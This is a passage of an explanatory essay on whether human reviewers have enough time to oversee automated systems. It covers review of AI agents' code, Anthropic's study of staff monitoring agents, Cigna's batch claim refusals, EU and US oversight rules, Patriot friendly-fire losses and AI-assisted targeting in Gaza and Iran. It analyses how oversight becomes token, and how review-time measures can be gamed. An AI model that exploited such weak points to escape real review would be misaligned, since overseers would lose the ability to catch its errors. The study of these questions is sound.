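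A correction to a help page might need only an automated check. A change to the login system might need tests written by people as well as by agents, a scan by conventional security software and approval from whoever is responsible for that part of the code. The team could then release it to a small share of users first. Some of these checks depend on running the program or on rules that people wrote, so they would catch errors that a second language model shares with the first. Under this scheme, a change would count as output only after passing every check required for its type, so a developer would get no credit for submitting many unreviewed requests.

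The strongest argument for this approach is that reviewers spend the most time where a mistake would do the most damage. A team with ten hours of review time and 100 requests a day could spend six minutes on each. If 20 of the requests are risky, the team could instead spend 25 minutes on each of those and use the remaining 100 minutes to review ten of the other 80, chosen at random, for ten minutes each.

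Those random checks matter because the scheme depends on sorting the requests correctly. A one-line change to a setting can look trivial but expose a database. If an agent does the sorting, it may misjudge the risk for the same reason it made the error. Developers in a hurry also have a motive to describe their changes as minor. If agents produce many more risky changes, the reviewers will be overloaded again, so the team would still need a limit on those changes.

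Bhati's paper synthesizes other people's research and doesn't test the scheme. He proposes an experiment that would adjust the checks to the risk and measure whether the team saves time without letting more defects through. Both he and Monperrus would have people review high-risk changes, and they disagree mainly about the rest. Monperrus thinks approval by other agents is usually enough, while Bhati wants evidence that doesn't depend on a model's opinion. Bhati's position seems safer until someone measures how often the models that write code and the models that review it make the same mistakes.

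### Agents that wait for people

Anthropic has studied how its own employees manage large numbers of agents. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company had already found that human code review was slowing it down, and described this as an example of Amdahl's law. Under this law, the gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by the time the other parts take. If writing code takes half of a project's time and becomes ten times as fast, the whole project becomes only about 1.8 times as fast.

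*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 16 October 2026) found that by August interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. Reading everything their agents produced would have taken even non-technical employees half of their working week. Employees responded by monitoring their agents and building tools to see what the agents were doing, which the researchers call "meta-work". Inc. Russia, a business news site, reports from the study that such work grew from 10 to 22 percent of interactive sessions. These figures are shares of sessions and don't measure how much of their day employees spend managing agents.

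The study also gives a figure of 80 percent for waiting on people, but accounts differ on what it measures. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Inc. Russia and Dominguez, 2026) describes it as the share of session time that agents spend waiting for a person. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a *Fortune* article, describes it as the share of delays that come from waiting for a person. The second description could be true even if agents rarely waited.

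Even on the first reading, the figure is a poor measure of human slowness. Suppose an agent works for two minutes and then needs two minutes of its user's attention. If she runs one agent, it is idle half the time. If she runs five, each works for two minutes in every ten and is idle 80 percent of the time, though she is no slower than before and gets twice as much done. A single agent that did its two minutes of work in 30 seconds would also be idle 80 percent of the time.

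The idle time also includes the minutes she spends reading the agent's work. If a company counts those minutes as a loss, the quickest way to reduce the loss is to have people read less. In Inc. Russia's report, a Drexel University professor warns that employees get used to checks rarely changing the result, though their employer still holds them responsible when the system fails.

Some waiting is wasteful, such as when a finished request sits overnight because nobody saw it, or an agent stops to ask a question already covered in its instructions. A company could find this waste by recording separately how long someone had the agent's work open and how long nobody was looking at it. It could then reduce the unattended time without rushing reviewers.

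## Insurance claims and official decisions reviewed in seconds

A team can usually revert bad code it has merged, but someone whose insurer wrongly refuses to pay a medical bill, or whose welfare office wrongly cuts a benefit, has to notice the mistake and fight to have it corrected. Many laws therefore require a qualified person to make such decisions, or at least to be able to change them, but they rarely set a minimum time for doing so. A well-documented American case, involving the health insurer Cigna and a system that used no machine learning, shows how little time a reviewer can spend.

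### How Cigna refused claims in batches

Cigna calls the system PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". The news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described it in 2023 from internal documents and interviews with former employees. Cigna had drawn up a list of tests and treatments and the illnesses for which it would cover each one. Software compared some claims with the list. If the diagnosis and the test did not match, the software marked the claim for refusal and sent it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. Many states require a doctor's review before an insurer refuses a claim on medical grounds.

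Former employees said the doctors never saw the patients' records and signed the refusals in batches. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said, adding that 50 claims took ten seconds. Two former doctors said the claims lacked basic details such as the patient's gender, so a doctor who wanted to consider a claim had little information to judge it by.

One of the refused claims came from Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician with bone pain. His doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and a $350 blood test confirmed it. Cigna called the test medically unnecessary. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found it justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

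### An average of 1.2 seconds

According to the documents ProPublica saw, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of work.

A doctor can average 1.2 seconds per claim without looking at each one. For example, she would average 1.2 seconds if she spent one minute opening a batch of 50 claims, glancing down the list and signing it. At the pace the former doctor described, her average would be 0.2 seconds.

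The table shows how many doctors Cigna would have needed to review 300,000 claims more slowly, if each doctor spent all 340 of their working hours over the two months on reviews.

| Time per claim | Total hours | Full-time doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 100 | 0.3 |
| 1 minute | 5,000 | 15 |
| 5 minutes | 25,000 | 74 |
| 15 minutes | 75,000 | 221 |

Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that reviewing each refusal by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors. Having a nurse and then a doctor review a claim before refusing it, as was usual, could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had simply paid for many cheap tests. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list. It expected to refuse about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal, which was less than the usual review would have cost.

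The short reviews at Cigna were therefore part of the business case, whereas code reviewers and the curl security team ran short of time because their work grew faster than they could handle. Cigna also had no urgent reason to decide within seconds, because patients had already received their care and only payment was outstanding. Slower software would not have helped if doctors had still signed in batches without seeing the records.

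Cigna estimated that only 5 percent of patients would appeal a PxDx refusal. At that rate, 95 percent of refusals would have gone unchallenged even if every one had been wrong. A low appeal rate is therefore poor evidence that the refusals were right, especially when the bill is small enough that many people will just pay it.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the right diagnosis codes, and that it denies nobody care because the review happens after the care is given. Cigna also said it was "incorrect" that the system lets doctors reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details. A former executive, Ron Howrigon, doubted the stated purpose because Cigna had been paying these claims before. Both accounts may be partly true, since a list can speed up both the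 payment of claims that match it and the refusal of claims that don't. It is unclear how many claims PxDx approves.

### The figure in court

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. Judge Dale Drozd allowed part of the case to continue in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025). At that stage, a judge generally assumes the facts alleged in the complaint are true, so the order does not establish how PxDx worked.

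According to the complaint, Cigna's policies promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the system. Drozd held that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicts with the plan's plain language. He rejected Cigna's reading even under the legal standard most favourable to the company.

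California law separately allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to refuse care as medically unnecessary. On this requirement, the judge relied on the review time, writing that the doctors allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm if they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request.

However, Drozd dismissed the patients' claims for the unpaid benefits, though he let them amend those claims. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) quotes his finding that all six patients had failed to allege enough facts. A patient may be able to show that nobody read her insurance claim but not that her plan owed her the money.

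Drozd also removed three of the six patients from the legal claims about PxDx. A Cigna medical officer had stated that every PxDx refusal comes with a separate letter and that these three patients' insurance claims had none. The patients alleged that Cigna often fails to disclose its use of PxDx, but they offered no evidence. Patients will struggle to challenge a one-second review if they cannot find out how the insurer reviewed their claims.

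In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it for high-volume, low-cost tests and treatments, and to decide whether certain services were medically necessary. Cigna faces a second class action in Connecticut. It argued that the plaintiffs in that suit rely on a "misleading" news article and misunderstand how the company refuses claims, according to Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023).

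The two sides in the California case were still gathering evidence when they filed their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) on 24 August. Two patients remained in the case, and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The parties proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the patients to ask the court to let them represent a larger class. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027.

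### State laws on software and medical necessity

California has since tightened the rule that Drozd applied. Senate Bill 1120, known as the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect on 1 January 2025. Under the law, AI, algorithms and other software tools may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or other competent licensed professional may do so, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. Because the law covers any software tool, an insurer would gain little by arguing that its system is not an algorithm. The law also covers reviews after treatment.

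SB 1120 specifies what the reviewer must consider but sets no minimum review time. California does set deadlines for insurers' decisions, which give insurers a reason to review faster.

Other states have different rules. Arizona's House Bill 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each medical-necessity refusal individually, using independent medical judgment and not relying solely on a recommendation from any other source. The director therefore cannot sign a batch of refusals unread, but an insurer could still allow very little time per claim. Texas's Senate Bill 815, from 2025, bars insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make such a refusal, even in part. State insurance laws generally do not cover health plans that employers fund themselves, so many American workers get no protection from these laws.

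### What European law asks of a reviewer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for signs of malfunction, and interpret its output correctly. She must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, decide not to use the system, and intervene in its operation or halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. The article specifically says she must remain aware of automation bias.

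Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum time per decision and no maximum caseload. It requires oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Article 26 also requires an organisation using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A court could reasonably decide that "support", or the requirement that the overseer be able to interpret the output, includes having enough time, but this is not explicit in the text.

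Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately verify and confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist, before anyone acts on it. Legislators can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. The rule roughly doubles the reviewer time needed for each match, but it sets no minimum time for either check.

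According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as deciding who qualifies for public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

These duties might not apply to a European version of PxDx, because the Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. Data-protection law would still apply. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the first two, the person must at least be able to give their own view, contest the decision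 and get a human to intervene.

An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign each decision. In guidance revised in 2018, the EU's data-protection authorities said that human oversight must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. By that standard, a refusal is probably still an automated decision if the person who signs it has no access to the file. This guidance sets no minimum review time either, but a reviewer needs at least enough time to read all the relevant data.

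### What a reviewer needs besides time

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) offers practical advice rather than a legal interpretation, and adopts four conditions for human oversight from research by Sterz and colleagues. The system must give the reviewer a way to intervene. She must have enough information to judge its decisions and real freedom to override them. She also needs "fitting intentions", meaning that she is trying to prevent harm and treat people fairly.

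The paper separately recommends that organisations give reviewers enough time, which is not on this list. How much they need depends on the question. Someone can quickly confirm that a photograph shows a person driving, but needs longer to judge whether the driver is breaking the law. A single legal minimum for all decisions would therefore be too long for some and far too short for others.

In the paper's examples, reviewers failed for different reasons. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could officially change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. More time to review each case would not have helped advisers whose managers forbade changes.

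In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, a computer compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported and generated debt notices. Employees were supposed to check the notices, but many processed them without a proper review. Their performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy. The EDPS classes this as a failure of intentions, since the employees could in theory override the results. Pace also played a part, because time spent on a doubtful notice made the target harder to meet.

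If the former employees' accounts are accurate, Cigna's doctors lacked the information to judge a claim. The company also sent them a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases each had handled. The scorecard gave them a reason to keep up the pace, even if nobody told them to skip the file.

The EDPS also recommends that organisations treat a system as if it made the decisions itself when people rely heavily on its advice. The organisations would then have to justify their safeguards without counting a person's signature as one of them.

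### Checking a long analysis

A PxDx refusal depends on whether two codes match, which a doctor with the patient's file could check fairly quickly. Public services now use AI to write summaries and assessments that can run to several pages. Using policing as their example, Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that human review cannot make such uses both safe and efficient.

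Relins and Birks begin with narrow AI, a tool built for a single task, such as estimating the risk that someone will reoffend. The tool gives a score with a known error rate, and a police officer decides what to make of it using facts the tool didn't have, without having to repeat its calculation. A general-purpose language model instead produces the whole analysis that the officer would otherwise have done. To find a mistake in it, she must already know the right analysis or work it out herself. Relins and Birks conclude that automation can deliver the promised savings only to the extent that the police force relaxes its oversight.

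Suppose, with invented figures, that an officer spends three and a half hours reading a case file and half an hour writing a summary. A model writes the summary in a minute and cites a page for every point. She can check each point against its page in 30 minutes, which saves her three and a half hours. This check will catch an invented detail, but not a witness statement that the model left out. To find that, she has to read the whole file, so she saves at most the half hour of writing.

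The argument is therefore strongest for omissions and judgments about what matters, and weaker for claims that someone can trace to a source, which may be much faster to check than to write. Relins and Birks offer no measurements of how long officers take to check such documents, and their paper has not yet been peer reviewed. Their argument resembles Bainbridge's about operators who must check a computer's decisions, although an officer reviewing a report usually has more time than an operator watching a chemical plant.

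PxDx also shows that a narrow tool does not guarantee real oversight. A doctor could have added information the software lacked, but only if Cigna had given her the patient's records and time to read them.

A police force that saved full checks for documents behind serious decisions would have to identify those documents in advance, and Relins and Birks doubt that anyone can do this reliably. An incident summary may look routine until a supervisor uses it to decide whether someone needs protection. Relins and Birks want police forces to prefer narrow tools where these are adequate, and to stop using general-purpose AI in operations until researchers have tested it on specific policing tasks.

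### Review time as a test of compliance

A rule requiring reviewers to exercise independent judgment is hard to enforce because nobody can observe that judgment directly. Review time is much easier to measure, and many systems already log it. Very short times can show that no real review took place, although a reviewer may also spend a long time on a case without really reviewing it.

A regulator could calculate the maximum average time a reviewer spent on each decision from the number of decisions they signed and the hours they worked, without relying on the company's timers. According to ProPublica, one Cigna medical director refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. If she worked 340 hours in that time and did nothing else, she spent an average of at most about ten seconds on each claim.

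Averages from the timers are easy to manipulate. Suppose a regulator required an average of 60 seconds per refusal. A reviewer with a batch of 50 could spend about ten minutes on each of five claims and one second on each of the other 45. Her average would be 60 seconds, but she would have signed 90 percent of the refusals unread. The regulator would need to see how the times are distributed, and each claim would need its own timer.

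Individual review times can also mislead. An employee can leave a file open while she is away from her desk. A company can make its software wait a minute before the "refuse" button works, but, as with delayed advice, the reviewer may not spend that minute thinking about the claim. A company might also relabel refusals as coding errors so that they no longer count as medical decisions.

Requiring a written reason for each refusal would once have been a reasonable safeguard against hasty reviews, because writing the reason took some effort. A language model can now produce a plausible reason for every claim in a batch, so each reason would have to mention facts that an inspector can check against the patient's file.

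A regulator could use very short review times to decide where to investigate, and then check a sample of the decisions. It might pick 200 refusals at random, including those that nobody appealed, and ask independent doctors to decide them from the full records. If the doctors disagreed with 20 percent, the rate for all refusals would probably be between about 14 and 26 percent. At 15 minutes per claim, the doctors would need 50 hours, half the time Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on more than 300,000 claims.

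## Air defence and military targeting

Cigna's doctors could have taken longer over each claim without delaying anyone's treatment. The crew of an air-defence battery cannot take longer, because they must act before the incoming weapon hits its target. Staff planning air strikes on buildings largely set their own pace, since a building will usually still be there the next day.

### A Tornado mistaken for a missile

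Patriot is a US Army system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. A battery has a radar, a control station for the crew and several launchers. In 2003 Patriot's computer classified objects by criteria people had programmed, so this case concerns older automation, not modern AI. During the invasion of Iraq that year, Patriot's job was to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. Crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars such as Patriot's.

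The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry into how a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado in the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time. The aircraft was returning from Iraq and had just begun its descent towards its base. The battery's radar screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming directly at the battery's crew, who had about one minute to decide whether to engage. They fired, and both airmen in the Tornado died.

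The computer had relied on the object's flight profile and other characteristics, including its failure to answer an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) radio query. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a descending Tornado met them. The aircraft didn't answer the encrypted form of the query because its equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. All coalition aircraft also used unencrypted codes, but the battery did not have them loaded.

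The battery queried the aircraft before the crew fired and got no reply. This seemed to confirm the symbol on the screen, but it was hardly independent evidence, because the lack of a reply was already one of the criteria the computer had used to classify the object as a missile. The crew also lacked a wider view of the airspace. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery. The inquiry thought that a wider view would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

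It also found that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Waiting would have given the crew new evidence, whereas in the experiments on delayed advice, a wait could help only if people used it to think. But if the object had been a missile, waiting would have used up time the crew needed to intercept it. The army had also trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

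The inquiry named eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria, rules of engagement, training, missing codes and planning of aircraft routes. Nearly all were in place before the symbol appeared. Investigators for US Central Command, which ran the war, similarly found that the crew had followed existing procedures and had not been negligent, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

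### Launchers on standby

Patriot has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises each engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Baum and Laux would call the first a gate and the second a switch.

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second look before each shot but kept the automatic mode, which needed no approval to fire. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and led the army's study of the human side of the accidents. His *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how units in effect added an approval step by putting their launchers on standby, so that the system could select a target but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status.

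On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Analysts later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the battalion's engagements ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare them. But the batteries under him were in automatic mode, which he either didn't know or had forgotten under pressure, so the first launcher to become ready fired. In Hawley's account, the interceptor switched on its own seeker near the end of its flight, found no ballistic missile and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

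Central Command's account differs somewhat. It concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile, according to a *Washington Post* article preserved in the AI Incident Database. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the published summary does not explain the mistake, but says that the command centre's staff "had to quickly launch" an interceptor. Two reports of the same missile must have looked like confirmation, but if the same interference caused both, the second was not further evidence of a missile.

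An army board recommended reprimanding the officer because he had not aborted the interceptor in flight, although Patriot allows this. Hawley thinks the board judged him in hindsight, since the crews had done what the army trained them to do.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot a substantial success against its intended targets. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or deaths. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

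Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one in every 20,500 flights. These were 18 percent of its 11 engagements because there were so few real missiles. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had made the same two mistakes, the share would have been about 0.2 percent, and an operator who trusted every alarm would have been right nearly every time.

The board found that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that operators had learned to trust the software. It said this design would be needed for heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to this war. It asked for changes to the software, displays and training to give operators more involvement and control.

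The board also found faults that more operator control would not have fixed. The encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and air-defence systems shared too little information. The board wanted the army to correct both problems and add safe corridors for returning aircraft. These measures would identify many friendly aircraft before a crew had to judge them within a minute.

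*Machine Failing* (2024) traces the Patriot losses further back, to flaws in how the military buys and develops software. Friendly fire has also continued since the changes to Patriot. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down another US Navy F/A-18, over the Red Sea. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the loss to many problems, some of them systemic.

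### What Hawley thinks a crew can do

Hawley wasn't surprised by the losses of 2003. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to fight the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and objects are easier to confuse. When the army introduced Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance against using the automatic mode. In the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq's Scud missiles left too little time for a person to take part in every step, so units switched to automatic. The army came home with more faith in the mode than Hawley thought it deserved, and he warned against this in a 1992 paper. The army later reduced both its operators' training and the experience of its crews.

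After the losses, the general who ran the army's air-defence school asked how to keep a crew vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley doubts that anyone can. In the Tornado incident, the crew had a minute to both work out what was happening and make the decision.

American law and policy had long required "positive human control" of such systems. Hawley says nobody defined the phrase clearly, and that in practice it could mean little more than having a person at the console. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. Crews need to learn from difficult cases when to trust the system and when to question it, but army training had concentrated on drills with a fixed right answer.

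The army later added checks before an engagement and began training crews on incidents like those of 2003. Trainees now learn to query the system about how it has classified an object. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was not much longer than before, and that operators still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

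The most drastic change came after the second loss, when the US Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred Patriot crews from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says that ballistic missiles often arrive before a crew can get permission, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. The restriction did no harm in 2003 because no more missiles came, but it was still in place when he wrote.

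Hawley does not want a person to approve every shot. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 20 missiles will hit a base in one minute and a crew needs 15 seconds to judge each one. If the crew must approve every shot, they can authorise only four interceptions, and the other 16 missiles go unopposed. Hawley accepts that the system must act largely by itself in such a saturation attack. The crew can decide beforehand when to put it in that mode, but they must then know whether they are facing a mass attack or many friendly aircraft.

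### The Pentagon's rule on human judgment

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it reissued in January 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not say what level is appropriate or require a person to approve each attack. Like the civilian rules on oversight, it sets no minimum time for a decision.

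It does require a weapon to complete its engagements within a timeframe and area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If the weapon can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. Human judgment may therefore come before the attack, when someone decides where, when and against what the weapon may act.

The directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Senior officials, including two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must normally review such a weapon before the military develops or fields it.

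The main exemption from that review covers weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against time-critical or saturation attacks. An operator must supervise these weapons and be able to stop an engagement. They may target only materiel, such as missiles or drones. The directive's other requirements still apply.

This exception is sensible when the attacker determines how much time there is to respond. It still depends on correct identification, because a system restricted to targeting materiel can mistake an aircraft with two people on board for a missile.

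The directive deals with weapons. By its definition, software that recommends targets to a planning staff is not an autonomous weapon as long as people select the targets, even if they accept nearly every recommendation.

### Twenty seconds for a target

The best-known allegation about rushed approvals in planned targeting concerns Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call published Yuval Abraham's investigation of a system called Lavender. The investigation drew on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

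According to their account, Lavender used AI to rate how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, and early in the war it marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. The officers reportedly knew that about 10 percent of the system's identifications were wrong. One source reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. That check would catch a woman marked by mistake but miss a male civilian whose phone use or contacts resembled a militant's.

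The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. The military said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the military's own additional restrictions.

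The two sides therefore agree that intelligence staff used such a tool, but disagree about what it did and how the staff used it. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by a US Air Force officer, counts Lavender among systems that generate target recommendations, but mentions it only in passing. The 20-second figure remains an allegation from an anonymous source. A rule requiring independent examination does not refute it, since officers in a hurry may not follow the rule. Records of how long officers kept each file open, and what they looked at, would be better evidence than either statement.

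If the account is accurate, the shortage of time was largely the military's own choice. Reviewing 37,000 people for twenty seconds each takes about 206 hours. Ten minutes each would take about 6,170 hours, which 100 officers working 12 hours a day could complete in just over five days. The calculation overstates the work if officers did not review everyone on the list. It also assumes that ten minutes would be enough, which is doubtful when the question is whether to kill someone. One source said that commanders pressed for more targets and that staff lowered the threshold on days when they had too few.

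### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

American forces used AI on a larger scale in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. They reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026) reports more than 2,000 by the following week, and the Washington Institute gives more than 13,000 in 38 days. That averages about 340 a day, within the range of 300 to 500 that Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) estimated after three weeks.

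Much of the work was done with the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence reports, identifies possible targets and suggests ways to strike them. People familiar with the operations told Manson that the system also used Anthropic's language model Claude. Craig Jones, who studies war at Newcastle University, told Fortune (2026) that strikes at this speed and volume would have been impossible or almost impossible without AI.

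Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in a video reported by DefenseScoop that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot, but that AI can cut processes that took hours or days to seconds. His spokesman told Manson that AI screens the data first, which lets analysts concentrate on verification.

Neither statement gives the time a person spends approving a target. Cooper's "seconds" describe how fast the tools sift data, which could get faster without any change in review time. Some of the time saved may have been clerical. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress that analysts had previously switched between eight disconnected screens. The time saved on switching could go into checking. Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) calls it a misunderstanding that humans are out of the loop or that strikes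 are approved in seconds.

The number of targets can't settle the question either, because it doesn't show how many people did the work or when. Staff could have prepared many of the first day's targets weeks earlier. At 340 targets a day, checking each one for two hours would take about 57 people working 12-hour shifts. But if one commander working the same hours also had to approve every target, she would have about two minutes for each.

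More time helps only if the reviewer looks at the right information. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that a strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab drew attention to AI targeting. According to *Measure what the machine does, not what it means*, an essay on LessWrong, a preliminary US inquiry found that the strike relied on outdated intelligence that did not reflect the school's long-standing civilian status. Openly available satellite images would have shown a sports field beside the building. This suggests that an analyst with time to look at a recent image could have caught the error, but it doesn't establish that an AI system proposed the target or that anyone approved it too quickly.

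The essay replies to the neuroscientist Uri Maoz, who considers the debate about keeping humans in the loop a comforting distraction. He is more concerned about what he calls an intention gap, which opens when people don't know what an AI system is really working towards. If he is right, an officer with a whole afternoon to review a target might still approve it without understanding why the system had proposed it, though she could notice a sports field without that understanding.

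Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September also warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An article in War Room (2026), an online journal of the US Army War College, predicts that people inside systems that run at machine speed will bundle decisions together, defer too much to the AI and change settings without permission, which leaves at best an illusion of control. The prediction concerns future wars, but the former Cigna doctors described the same kind of bundling.

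### Which deadlines are imposed

Military officials have good reasons to value speed. If Patriot's crews had been slower in 2003, some of the nine Iraqi missiles might have landed on the people the crews were protecting. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with getting threat warnings to aircraft cockpits in two or three seconds during the Iran war, instead of 20 or 30 minutes. A long check before each warning would make little sense, because a false warning may cause a needless detour but a late one can kill the crew.

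Militaries cannot always set their own pace in planned targeting, because some attacks also have deadlines. A mobile missile launcher may fire and drive away within minutes, so waiting for another analyst could mean losing it and letting it fire again.

The broadest argument for speed is competition. Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, speaks of a "have, have-not world" in which a system that can destroy a target within seconds of detecting it, instead of hours, makes an adversary obsolete. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* reports that American commanders give assurances that AI will support decisions to strike without controlling them, but says that China and Russia have no qualms about replacing people. A side that waits for human approval may lose its weapons before it can use them if its opponent doesn't wait.

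That could well happen in a duel between missile batteries. It is much less likely with a warehouse or headquarters that has stood in the same place for years, because the building will still be there however fast the enemy acts. Karp also sells the system in question. Arguments for speed sometimes move from one kind of case to the other. According to The Nation (2026), when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, a senior official brought up shooting down enemy missiles in a nuclear war. Few decisions have a tighter deadline, but that example is little help in judging how long an officer should spend on a list of buildings.

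Comments by Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, suggest that commanders create much of the pressure to act quickly themselves. He told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". He says the targeting systems produce as many potential targets as possible but do not address whether striking more of them wins the war. By late November, nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. This weakens the claim that a high daily number of strikes justified shorter checks, though it doesn't prove that fewer or slower strikes would have worked better.

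Supporters could answer that a rapid opening attack protects the attacker's own forces by destroying missiles and radars before the enemy can use them. The argument is persuasive for those targets, but it justifies a pace of 300 to 500 targets a day less well three weeks later, when planners had presumably already struck many of the most urgent ones.

Supporters also expect AI to make strikes more precise, which would partly make up for shorter checks. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early American use of AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm. Civilian harm rose after the US began using AI there, though other changes in the campaign could also have contributed.

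Mistakes made in haste can also cost a force its speed, as Patriot's crews found when they lost their authority to fire.

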